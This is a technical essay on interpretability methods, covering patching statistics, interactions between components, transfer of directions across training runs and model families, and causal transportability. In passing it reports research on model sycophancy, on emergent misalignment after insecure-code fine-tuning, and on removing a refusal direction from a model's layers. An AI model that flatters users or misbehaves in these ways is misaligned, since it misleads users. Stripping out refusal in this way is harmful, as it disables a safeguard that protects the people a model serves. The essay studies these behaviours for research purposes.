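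An experiment by Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, shows how little a searched maximum can mean. The essay argues against inferring consciousness from a model's first-person language, and an appendix tests whether a model's choice of one token affects its later predictions through identifiable internal states. Khadangi calls this recursive mediation. For each prompt, Khadangi took the two most probable next tokens, forced the model to continue from each, and then gave both runs the same six further tokens. The measure of how much the two runs' predictions differ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence $J$, which is 0 when they are identical. Khadangi overwrote states in one run with states from the other and computed

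$$M = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(1 - \frac{J_{\text{patched}}}{J_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Khadangi searched every layer and several positions and kept the highest value for each prompt. The average of these values over each model's four or eight prompts was 1.000 for seven of the eight models and 0.985 for Zamba2-1.2B.

A perfect score at some site is unsurprising because the two runs differ only in the forced token. In an ordinary transformer, overwriting the first layer's input at that token's position turns one run into the other, so $M$ is 1 there however the model works. If the search included that position, the maximum had to be 1. Khadangi cautions that the statistic is evidence "that a strong causal route exists", not that every layer takes part equally. But that route may consist only of the forced token.

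Khadangi also looked for the smallest group of layers whose stored attention states recover 80% of the effect. This is more informative because it measures how much has to be moved. In three models, this group contained about 40% of the layers when Khadangi divided them into six blocks, but 61% with two blocks, where no group can be smaller than about half.

One remedy for the noise is to choose the site on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose their layer this way in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, and warn that scanning all layers on the test data would inflate the result. Another remedy is to select the control too, by taking the best of several candidates. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares a selected set of attention heads with the best of several random sets from the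 same layers. It uses only three random sets per training run, though, which would be too few to match a search over thousands of candidates.

### Why separate shares don't add up

The gap between restoring and corrupting has an exact form. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output of the clean run and $Y_{00}$ that of the corrupted run. The first digit stands for the rest of the model and the second for the component under study, so $Y_{01}$ is the corrupted run with the component restored and $Y_{10}$ the clean run with it corrupted. The two effects are

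$$\text{restoring} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{corrupting} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The corrupting effect is therefore the restoring effect plus the interaction, $I$. The total effect, $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, is the effect of restoring only the component, plus the effect of restoring everything else, plus $I$. The interaction is +1 in the AND model and −1 in the OR model.

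This is the main result of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the restoring effect the pure indirect effect and the corrupting effect the natural indirect effect. Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect, however, matches the restoring version. The paper concludes that the usual patching estimate, which comes from corrupting, mixes the effect through the component with an interaction.

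Which of the two estimates is "pure", however, depends on which text is labelled clean. If a researcher calls "key" the clean text and "keys" the corrupted one, the same two experiments swap names, but their estimates still differ by the same interaction, $I$. For grammatical number, there is no reason to prefer either labelling, because neither text is a damaged version of the other.

They also show what makes the interaction large. For smooth later layers,

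$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two runs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. If the later layers simply add the two contributions, the interaction is zero.

An invented example with two components shows the consequence for percentages. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when A and B are clean and 0 when they are corrupted, and let the logit difference be

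$$D = -2 + a + b + 3ab$$

| A | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | +3 |
| corrupted | clean | −1 |
| clean | corrupted | −1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | −2 |

Corrupting either component loses 4 of the natural gap of 5, so each has a share of 80% and the shares add up to 160%. Restoring either component gains only 1, so each has a share of 20% and the shares add up to 40%. The remaining 3 points appear only when both components are clean, so they are included in both shares under corrupting and in neither under restoring. With $D = -2 + 4a + 4b - 3ab$, each component's share is instead 20% under corrupting and 80% under restoring.

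With more components, every pair, triple and larger group can add its own term. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs alone.

### Interactions in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Small that can each partly compensate for the loss of the other. Their prompts described, for example, a war that lasted from 1732 to a year beginning with 17, so the model should prefer endings above 32. Ablating one layer lowered this preference by 0.374, and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517. Because of the compensation, ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the separate effects.

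They then ranked all attention heads by each effect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the two texts differ in a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the choice between the two effects hardly matters for phrases like the running example. For indirect object identification (IOI), the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names in GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15.

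The next table shows results for four of GPT-2 Small's heads on the IOI task, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair contains three different names.

| Head | Role | Restoring | Corrupting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 9, head 9 | copies the right name | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| layer 5, head 5 | helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
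| layer 8, head 6 | signals which name to avoid | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| layer 10, head 7 | writes against the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

The name-copying head ranks first of 144 by restoring but only 12th by corrupting. The head that helps detect the repeated name ranks 19th by restoring and second by corrupting. Its low score under restoring makes sense, because the heads that would use its signal have no repeated name to act on in the corrupted prompt.

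Groups of heads can interact even more strongly. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, since corrupting them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the output toward the wrong name, so corrupting them too raised the difference by 1.08.

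Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as a warning that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. For single components this takes little extra compute, because a researcher who has already corrupted a state needs only one more run, with the state restored. They don't offer a correction. Switching to restoring states would push eight of the nine heads that track the repeated name out of the top 26. Only a search over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for all interactions, which is infeasible in large models.

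The interaction doesn't identify which other components are involved. Four backup heads in the IOI circuit have negative interactions, as expected if they duplicate the name movers, but corrupting the name movers barely changed the effects of three of them. The roles in the table also come from earlier manual work on this circuit, so the numbers would be harder to interpret in a less closely studied model.

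### One coordinate, the rest, or the whole state

Shares can also fail to add up within a single state. As in directional ablation, a direction splits any state into a coordinate along it and a remainder at right angles to it. A researcher can overwrite only the coordinate, only the remainder, or the whole state. If the direction captures everything relevant, overwriting the coordinate should have the same effect as overwriting the whole state, and overwriting the remainder should not change the behaviour.

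Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran this comparison for sycophancy on 64 questions, each with a sycophantic and a normal answer. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to the sycophantic answer, as a difference in average log-probability per token. This difference was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the opposite one, a gap of 0.3968. They then corrupted the sycophantic run at layer 20, at every position of the answer. The direction they used was the average difference between states in sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers.

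| Replaced with the value from the other run | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|
| coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
| everything at right angles to it | 48.51% |
| whole state | 80.80% |

A single coordinate carries a large share of the effect, but the rest of the state carries more. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that these percentages are not additive, but here they nearly are. The two parts sum to 78.24%, which leaves an average interaction of only about 2.6 percentage points. Replacing the whole state still leaves 19% of the gap, probably because later layers can still access the original instruction at its own positions.

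The same direction is much more useful for controlling the model than for explaining it. Steering along it lowered the model's sycophancy score, as rated by a judge, from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and 2,998 edges were enough to produce almost all of that effect. These edges show how steering affects the output, but the model may produce most of its ordinary sycophancy in other ways.

Nearly all of the effect on refusal of harmful requests seemed to pass through one coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu corrupted 3,000 selected edges before layer 15, which lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.943 to −9.734. Restoring only the coordinate along the refusal direction, at every prompt token, raised the log-odds to 4.099, reversing 94.2% of the drop. Corrupting random sets of edges left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70, so the drop was specific to the selected edges.

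The figures of 94.2% for refusal and 29.73% for sycophancy aren't comparable measures of how concentrated each behaviour is in one direction, because the refusal experiment tested restoring and the sycophancy experiment tested corrupting. More importantly, the corrupted values for refusal came from a run in which the researchers had removed the refusal direction from every layer, and they had selected the edges for their ability to rebuild that coordinate, so putting it back should undo much of the damage. The sycophancy experiment used a different instruction, which can change the state in any direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accordingly limit the refusal result to the intervention used in that experiment and don't claim that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

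### Blocking a path

Instead of replacing a state, a researcher can block the route from the component that writes it to a component that reads it. Ma and colleagues used this to test for what they call a hidden API, a compact internal state that several later computations reuse. They saved a model's state after it had read a description, for example of a set of relations, and only then chose what to ask about it. From such states in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B they learned a compact code. When they transplanted this code between runs, they could measure how much of the effect depended on a path:

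$$MF = \frac{\Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{blocked}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

The mediated fraction averaged 0.749 for 25 paths aligned with the code and 0.150 for 25 null paths. The null paths matched the aligned paths in the distance between layers, the size of the activations and how strongly they respond to overwriting in general, among other properties. This makes them good controls for the possibility that blocking any such path would do similar damage.

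But Ma and colleagues chose the aligned paths in a way that weakens the comparison. According to their supplement, they kept a path if blocking it reduced the target effect and restoring the code recovered it. The mediated fraction measures the same reduction, so a high value for these paths is partly a result of the selection. The restoration scores, 0.683 for the aligned paths and 0.121 for the null paths, have the same problem. They fixed the threshold on separate validation data, which guards against paths that passed by luck, but the null paths still aren't comparable because they didn't have to pass the same test.

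The result is evidence that the effect depends heavily on some paths. To show that the learned code is good at finding them, Ma and colleagues could have chosen paths by the code alone, before blocking any. They could also have picked the null paths with the largest effects and compared them with the strongest paths found using the code.

The 0.749 figure can't be added up over paths either. If it is an average over paths blocked one at a time, any two typical paths for the same effect would together account for about 150% of it, as A and B did under corrupting. Paths that depend on one another would produce such a result. Conversely, Ma and colleagues point out that redundant routes can compensate when one is blocked, which would make a path seem less important than it is.

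## What do independently trained checkpoints add?

Percentages such as Ma and colleagues' mediated fraction describe one trained model. A random seed usually determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training text. With another seed, the same architecture, data and settings would have produced different weights. The state at "cabinet" might then carry the subject's number in a different direction, at a different layer, or not at all. Researchers can check this with an independently trained checkpoint, which comes from a separate run with its own seed.

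### Repeating, transferring and mapping

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for the subject's number at "cabinet" after layer 8, and it has passed a crossed overwrite with good controls. With a second training run, the researcher can do three more tests.

The researcher can repeat the whole analysis on a second training run, keeping only the hypothesis and the procedure, and search from scratch, choose a layer again and rerun every control. If the search finds a direction again, this training recipe probably tends to produce one, though not necessarily in the same place. The result may also fail to repeat. In Quirke's toy transformer, only one of three runs developed a compact state for the requested operation.

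In direct transfer, the researcher adds the first run's unmodified direction to the second run's states, or replaces one of those states with an unmodified state from the first run. This is more demanding because it requires the second run to represent the subject's number in the same coordinates as the first.

In mapped transfer, the researcher fits a function that translates the first run's states into the second run's, then applies it to the direction. The meaning of a successful transfer depends on how flexible the function is and what data it was fitted to.

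| Test | What the researcher brings from the first run | What a failure may only mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | hypothesis and procedure | the search missed the mediator |
| Direct transfer | the state or direction itself | the runs use different coordinates |
| Mapped transfer | the translated state or direction | the map is poor |

### One run is one observation

Snapshots of one run can't replace a second run. Jin and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model at three points in its training. Such snapshots help show when a mechanism appears, but each starts from the weights of the one before. If the model happens to encode the subject's number along a certain direction early on, later snapshots can inherit that direction, so finding it in all three adds little to finding it in one. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same problem.

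A claim about a training recipe has as many observations as there are runs, however many prompts a researcher tests. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of an effect between runs and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ its standard deviation between prompts within a run. If a researcher tests $R$ runs on $N$ prompts each, drawn separately for every run, the standard error of the average effect is

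$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{RN}}$$

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose that $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1 and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 2, in units of the logit difference. One run with 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.00. Five runs with 100 prompts each give 0.46, using a twentieth as many prompts in total. A researcher who has only one run can't estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and would compute a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02 from the prompts. That is correct for this one model, but fifty times too small for a conclusion about the training recipe.

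Finding a mediator in every one of a few runs is also only weak evidence that training reliably produces it. If three of three runs develop the mediator, the share of all runs that would develop it could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. With nine of nine, this lower bound rises to 72%.

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model many times, so they rely on public collections. PolyPythias (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) repeats the pretraining of small Pythia models with new seeds, and includes nine runs of a 70-million-parameter model. DataDecide (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 data recipes and has three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model for each, which differ only in the seed that sets both the initial weights and the data order. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies models built on DataDecide.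 It reports that refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 on average between models that share a pretraining run, and at 0.811 between models from different pretraining seeds of the same recipe, so for refusal, two fine-tuned copies of one base model are close to a single observation.

### The same computation in rotated coordinates

Two independently trained models can compute exactly the same thing, yet transferring a state directly from one to the other can still fail. Suppose a state has only two numbers. In model A, the first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The later layers multiply the first number by 3 to get the logit difference between "are" and "is".

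Model B holds the same information after a quarter turn:

$$h_B = R\,h_A, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A plural subject in the present tense has the state (1, −1) in A and (1, 1) in B. In B, the second coordinate holds the subject's grammatical number, so B's later layers multiply that coordinate by 3. The two models give the same logit difference for every text.

| Vector added | Effect in A | Effect in B |
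|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | plural becomes singular, logit difference falls by 6 | present becomes past, logit difference unchanged |
| (0, −2) | past becomes present, logit difference unchanged | plural becomes singular, logit difference falls by 6 |

A's vector for "singular" is (−2, 0). Adding it to B unchanged alters the tense but not the subject's number. Rotating it by the same quarter turn gives (0, −2), which has the same effect in B as the original has in A. If the models had differed by a half turn instead, adding the unchanged vector to B would have raised the logit difference by 6.

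The same thing can happen in a full-sized model. If a matrix $W$ reads the states in A, then B can read its own with $WR^\top$, because

$$WR^\top (R\,h_A) = W h_A$$

A rotation also leaves the length of a state unchanged, so normalising by length doesn't interfere. We can't tell from the outputs alone which coordinates a model uses.

To find the rotation, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and collects the states in two matrices, $A_1$ and $A_2$, with one state per row and the averages subtracted. The Procrustes method then picks the rotation (or reflection) that brings the second set of states as close as possible to the first:

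$$\hat O = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F$$

### Rotation between real training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this idea on the nine 70-million-parameter Pythia runs and on a two-layer toy network with about 104,000 parameters. The toy network reads strings of three kinds of brackets. At every position it outputs the current symbol, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has been valid so far.

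McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one run and measured how well they reconstructed the states of the other runs. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average state.

| | Toy network | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Applied directly to another run | below 0 at every internal site | −2.11 to +0.75, depending on the site |
| Applied after a fitted rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

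Direct transfer clearly fails. McCann concludes from the recovery that the runs compute the same function up to a rotation, but the recovery alone doesn't show this. In the toy network, the autoencoder also rebuilt random noise, scoring 0.94 to 0.98, when the noise had the right average and covariance. A rotation that only lines up the directions in which the states vary most could therefore score nearly as well.

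A more specific test is whether the same feature responds to the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation of a feature's activity between runs was at most 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. With the rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the site. The rotation therefore recovers a good deal of shared structure but leaves much unmatched. McCann also compared five toy networks whose outputs were almost the same. After their weights were aligned as closely as possible, the effects of ablating each of ten components in one network only moderately predicted the effects in the other four, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

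McCann further argues that earlier work overstated how well features carry over between models, because it compared only the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild a state. In Pythia, the best match for such a direction in another run had an average cosine above 0.9 at the middle layers, even though the autoencoder failed there. Such high matches should be rare if a random rotation separates the runs, because the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from identical random weights and kept many of those initial directions, in which case the matches would not be evidence about the models.

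The evidence that the rotations are large is better than the evidence that they are random. McCann measured the distance between each rotation and no rotation at all, which depends only on the number of dimensions $d$ and the trace (the sum of the diagonal):

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\operatorname{tr} R}$$

The trace divided by $d$ is the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version. The average distance in Pythia was 31.99, where random rotations would give 32.00, so the axes of two runs are practically unrelated. This match doesn't establish that the rotations are random, because the quarter turn in the example isn't random but also has a trace of 0 and gives exactly the random prediction for two dimensions, $\sqrt{4} = 2$. McCann also compared the rotations' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no difference, but a fixed shift of every coordinate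 by one place would pass that test too. McCann did rule out that the rotations are close to a reordering of the coordinates.

By the same measurement, snapshots from one training run are not independent. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, the distance was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 instead of 0. But an autoencoder trained on the early snapshot failed on the late one, with an explained variance of −0.86, and reached 0.73 after a rotation. So in this run, a saved direction could stop working even though the coordinates were still related. This result comes from one pair of snapshots at one layer.

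### When a vector works better in the wrong model

McCann also built three steering vectors in one toy network and added them, unchanged, to four others:

| Steering vector | Result in the other four networks |
|---|---|
| shifts the bracket depth | same effect as in its own network (ratio 1.02) |
| suppresses the "invalid" verdict | same effect at about four times the dose |
| strengthens the signal for closing brackets | at half strength, accuracy falls by 0.183, with no effect in its own network; at full strength, 8.43 times the effect |

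The depth vector transferred cleanly because McCann copied the first network's input and output weights into these four networks and froze them. The direction that sets the predicted depth was therefore the same in all five from the start. McCann attributes the dose penalty partly to the shared output weights, which fix part of the direction, and partly to how each network handles invalid strings internally, which determines the rest.

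A larger effect after transfer can be a sign of damage. The third vector had the largest effect, but it was supposed to strengthen one signal, and it made the others less accurate at a strength that did nothing in its own network. In the two-dimensional example, A's vector for "singular" altered the tense in B, and a measure of any change in the output would have counted that as an effect.

McCann tested three vectors (for sentiment, for names and for the size of numbers) across runs of Pythia-70m that share no weights. All three changed the other runs' predictions more than their own run's, by a factor of 1.8 to 10, which McCann calls "inverted" transfer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change in the predictions but not its direction, so the result doesn't show whether the vectors had the opposite effect in the other runs, or whether any text became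 more positive. Adding random vectors of equal length to the other runs would show how much of the change any foreign vector causes.

McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before moving it and counts the Pythia result as support. However, the steering experiments tested only unrotated vectors. Their failure fits the rotation account, but the vectors would also have failed if the two runs had learned different features.

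### A close fit that does not work

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested the transfer of whole states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which differ in size as well as in training run. Both models received the same text and a question that requires combining several facts from it. A linear map translated the states of Pythia-160M, taken after about two thirds of its layers, into the space of Pythia-410M. The translated states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own states.

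The table shows how often the receiver's reply contained the right answer across 396 questions. The row for other questions covers only 383 of them.

| State in the receiver | Right answers |
|---|---|
| no intervention | 8.84% |
| its own state, written back | 8.84% |
| its own state plus a small translated vector | 9.26% |
| translated state | 0.25% |
| translated state, rescaled to natural length | 0.76% |
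| translated state from another question | 0.52% |
| random vector of natural length | 0.00% |
| zeros | 0.25% |

The self-overwrite left the score unchanged, so the procedure for writing states works. The translated vectors were far too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with a natural length of 68.7, but rescaling them barely helped. Adding a small translated vector made no clear difference, since the interval for the change runs from −0.42 to +1.26 percentage points.

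The right question's state did almost as badly as states from other questions. It should have done clearly better if its content mattered, so the results suggest that it carries nothing specific. Zhang and Xin draw the opposite conclusion from the poor score with other questions' states.

The error is also larger than a cosine of 0.97 suggests, because the part of the translated state perpendicular to the natural one is about 23% as long as the translated state. The difference in state that distinguishes one question's answer from another's could easily be smaller than that.

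The destruction is good evidence that a close fit does not make a state usable. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because the sender may have had nothing useful to transfer. The receiver answered only 35 of the 396 questions (8.84%) correctly without help, and it did no better (8.33%) when the smaller model passed on, as ordinary text, what it had read. A task that the sender solves and the receiver doesn't would have been a fairer test.

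### A map that supplies the answer

Zhang and Xin trained their map to reproduce states. If researchers instead train a map to produce right answers, it may learn to do so without using information from the sender. For example, suppose they train the map $\hat h = Wh + b$ on examples where the receiver's correct output is always "is". If $W = 0$ and $b$ is one of the receiver's own singular states, the map scores perfectly even though its output doesn't depend on the sender.

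Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran into a subtler version of this problem in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*. They gave the sender a passage and the receiver the same passage with the answer blanked out, then tested whether the sender's internal states could supply the missing answer. The sender and receiver were the same model in most of their experiments, so the results are more about transfer between texts than between training runs. But the problem with trained maps would be the same in both cases.

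One trained module, which selected and combined the sender's states for the receiver, reached an accuracy of 0.677. The receiver scored about 0.19 without useful information. Deng and colleagues then added two controls:

- With a wrong source, the module gets states from a different passage. Accuracy should drop to the level without useful information, but it was still 0.300. Much of the 0.677 therefore did not depend on the passage.
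- With an answer-disjoint split, no answer in the test appears in the training data. Two versions with trained adapters fell to 0.115 or lower, which suggests that they had memorised the training answers.

The two controls catch different shortcuts. Giving the module the wrong passage exposes one that answers from the question alone, because its score doesn't drop. A module that uses the sender's state only to select from a memorised list of answers passes this test, since its score does drop, but it fails on answers that are not on the list.

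Based on the controls, Deng and colleagues treat the headline result of 0.677 as an artefact. They rely instead on a version of the module with a different design, which reached 0.454 on unseen answers and only 0.069 with a wrong source.

They also tested how closely related two models have to be for one to use the other's stored attention states. An adapter let the receiver attend to a sender's states in addition to its own. They trained the adapter only on the receiver's own states, then tried it with three other models as senders, all with the same architecture and tokenizer as the receiver. With an instruction-tuned version, whose states had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the receiver's, accuracy was 0.550, compared with 0.225 for the strongest control. With a coding model (cosine similarity 0.9933) and a mathematics model (0.9810), the adapter did no better than the controls. When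 the sender came from another model family (GPT-Neo sending to Qwen), every variant they tried failed.

Maps with fewer adjustable numbers leave less room for such shortcuts. A rotation of Pythia-70m's 512-dimensional states has 130,816 of them. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used only seven, for a four-dimensional rotation and a scale, to move edits between three training runs of a video model, and recovered 94% to 99% of the intended change in motion in all six directions.

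### Transfer between model families

Models from different families differ in architecture, size and training data as well as random seed. A successful transfer between them is therefore evidence of something more widely shared, but a failed transfer is harder to explain.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, studied models that start to misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on insecure code. Syed counted how many of 115 replies contained code or references to insecure code, on prompts that mostly had nothing to do with programming. In each of four models, the direction was the average fine-tuned state minus the average original state, and Syed subtracted it while the fine-tuned model ran. Syed also translated each direction into the other three models. The next table shows the number of these replies before and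 after the subtraction. For translated directions, it shows the result from the most effective source model.

| Model steered | Its own direction | Most effective mapped direction | Controls the mapped direction failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 → 32 | 70 → 27, from Gemma | random, wrong source |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 → 32 | 79 → 33, from Qwen | random, orthogonal, wrong source |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 → 17 | 55 → 30, from Qwen | random, orthogonal |
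| Gemma-2-2B | 49 → 28 | no reduction | – |

A direction failed a control if the control had at least half the direction's effect. The models' own directions passed every control in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while Gemma's failed the random control with one of four seeds. Six of the twelve mapped directions reduced the number of replies with code, by 13 to 46, but all six failed the random control. Gemma's direction works better in Qwen than Qwen's own direction if judged only by these counts.

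Random vectors had large effects when Syed matched them to a mapped direction, but in the same models they changed at most 2 replies when matched to the model's own direction. Syed suggests that the models are sensitive to any disturbance near the misalignment direction, but the difference is probably due to length. The mapped directions may have been so much longer that any vector of that length would disrupt the model enough to suppress code. Scaling the mapped directions to the length of the model's own direction would test this.

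A further weakness is that Syed fitted each map on the 115 test prompts, fewer than the number of dimensions in a single state. If the data included states from both the original and the fine-tuned models, the map would have learned to turn the source model's difference between the two versions into the target model's, whether or not the source and target represent that difference in the same way. Much of the resulting direction would then come from how the map was fitted.

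Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided this problem by fitting their maps on 12,800 neutral texts with no labels for the concepts under study. They moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They also noticed that probes and steering vectors need different maps. If $h_B \approx M_{A\to B} h_A + b$, a steering vector $\delta$ is a change in the state, so it becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe instead scores a state by $w^\top h_A$. To apply it in B, one first has to translate B's state back into A's space:

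$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (M_{B\to A}\, h_B + b') = (M_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

For a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector, but for maps between spaces of different sizes they don't.

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the predictions on neutral text equally, so that a vector wouldn't look better just because it disturbed the model more. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering vector had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. The models seem to be more alike in the directions that detect a concept than in the directions that change it.

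This difference is less firm than the count of 11 suggests. The target models' own probes were nearly perfect, which makes the shares for transferred probes look high. On a scale that corrects for this, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the steering loss. Nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. All 12 come from the same three models, with each model involved in eight, so as evidence about language models in general they are closer to three observations than to 12.

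## What does transportability establish, and what does it leave open?

An edit found in one model or on one set of prompts can work elsewhere without acting on the model's own mechanism, and it can fail elsewhere even if the original finding was real. Causal inference has a formal theory of when a result carries over, but it addresses a different question from the one interpretability researchers usually ask.

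### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects measured in one population to another, where researchers can observe but not experiment. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result may be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is

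$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $do(x)$ means that the experimenters set the treatment to $x$, $y$ is the outcome and $z$ is the age group. $P$ refers to Los Angeles and $P^*$ to New York. The formula weights the trial's effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers of that age.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram to show what this assumes. They start with an ordinary causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and add a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. In the example, a square points to age and none points to the outcome. The missing arrow stands for the assumption that age-specific effects are the same in both cities. If squares pointed to every variable, no data from Los Angeles would help estimate the effect in New York.

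An effect is transportable if the diagram, the experiment and the observations from both settings allow only one value for it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a necessary and sufficient criterion for this, and a procedure that derives a formula for the effect whenever one exists. But the observations alone can't show that the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim give two diagrams that fit the same observations but require different formulas.

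### The same edit at 65% and at 35%

Suppose that a researcher writes a singular state into plural phrases. This changes the verb to "is" in 80% of short phrases, such as "The keys", and in 20% of long ones, such as "The keys near the cabinet". The overall success rate depends on the mix:

| Short phrases | Long phrases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% |
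| 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35% |

The edit's success rate on each type is the same in both mixes, but its overall success rate falls from 65% to 35%. A researcher who reported only the overall rate could mistake this fall for a failure to generalise, but could have predicted it from the separate rates for the two types without running the edit again.

If both mixes go through the same model, its weights are the same, so the edit has the same effect on any given text. The assumption can still fail if texts of the same type respond differently and the two mixes contain them in different proportions. Suppose length is irrelevant and the edit succeeds on 80% of phrases without a second noun but only 20% of phrases with one. In the first mix, half of the long phrases and none of the short ones contain a second noun, so the edit succeeds on 50% of the long phrases. In the second mix,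 all of the long phrases and none of the short ones contain a second noun. If 75% of the phrases in the second mix are long, reweighting by length predicts a success rate of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5%, but the true rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example that uses language skill as a proxy for age. New Yorkers may be older than Los Angeles residents with the same skill level, and if so, they may respond differently to the treatment.

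A task name can also be too coarse a type. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides four tasks into 32 variants and searches for a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the behaviour, on 600 prompts from each. Across 136 pairs of variants and three models, circuits from one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. The overlap between two circuits' connections did little to predict these failures. Among the strongest connections, median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, where 1 would mean identical sets.

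A different model has different weights, so squares in the selection diagram point to every variable the model computes. The researcher can then use the formula to transport a result only if they can defend the assumption that the two models share some part of the computation.

### Reweighting a mediator

Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a variable that lies between cause and outcome, which is closer to the question of mediation. Let $x$ be the subject's number, $z$ the state at "cabinet" and $y$ the verb. If two sets of prompts differ only in how the state depends on the subject, then

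$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)$$

For simplicity, suppose every state is clearly singular or clearly plural. After a singular subject, the model writes "is" 90% of the time if the state is singular and 10% if it is plural. On the original prompts, the state is singular 90% of the time, so the model writes "is" in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of cases. On harder prompts, where the state is singular only 60% of the time, the rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%.

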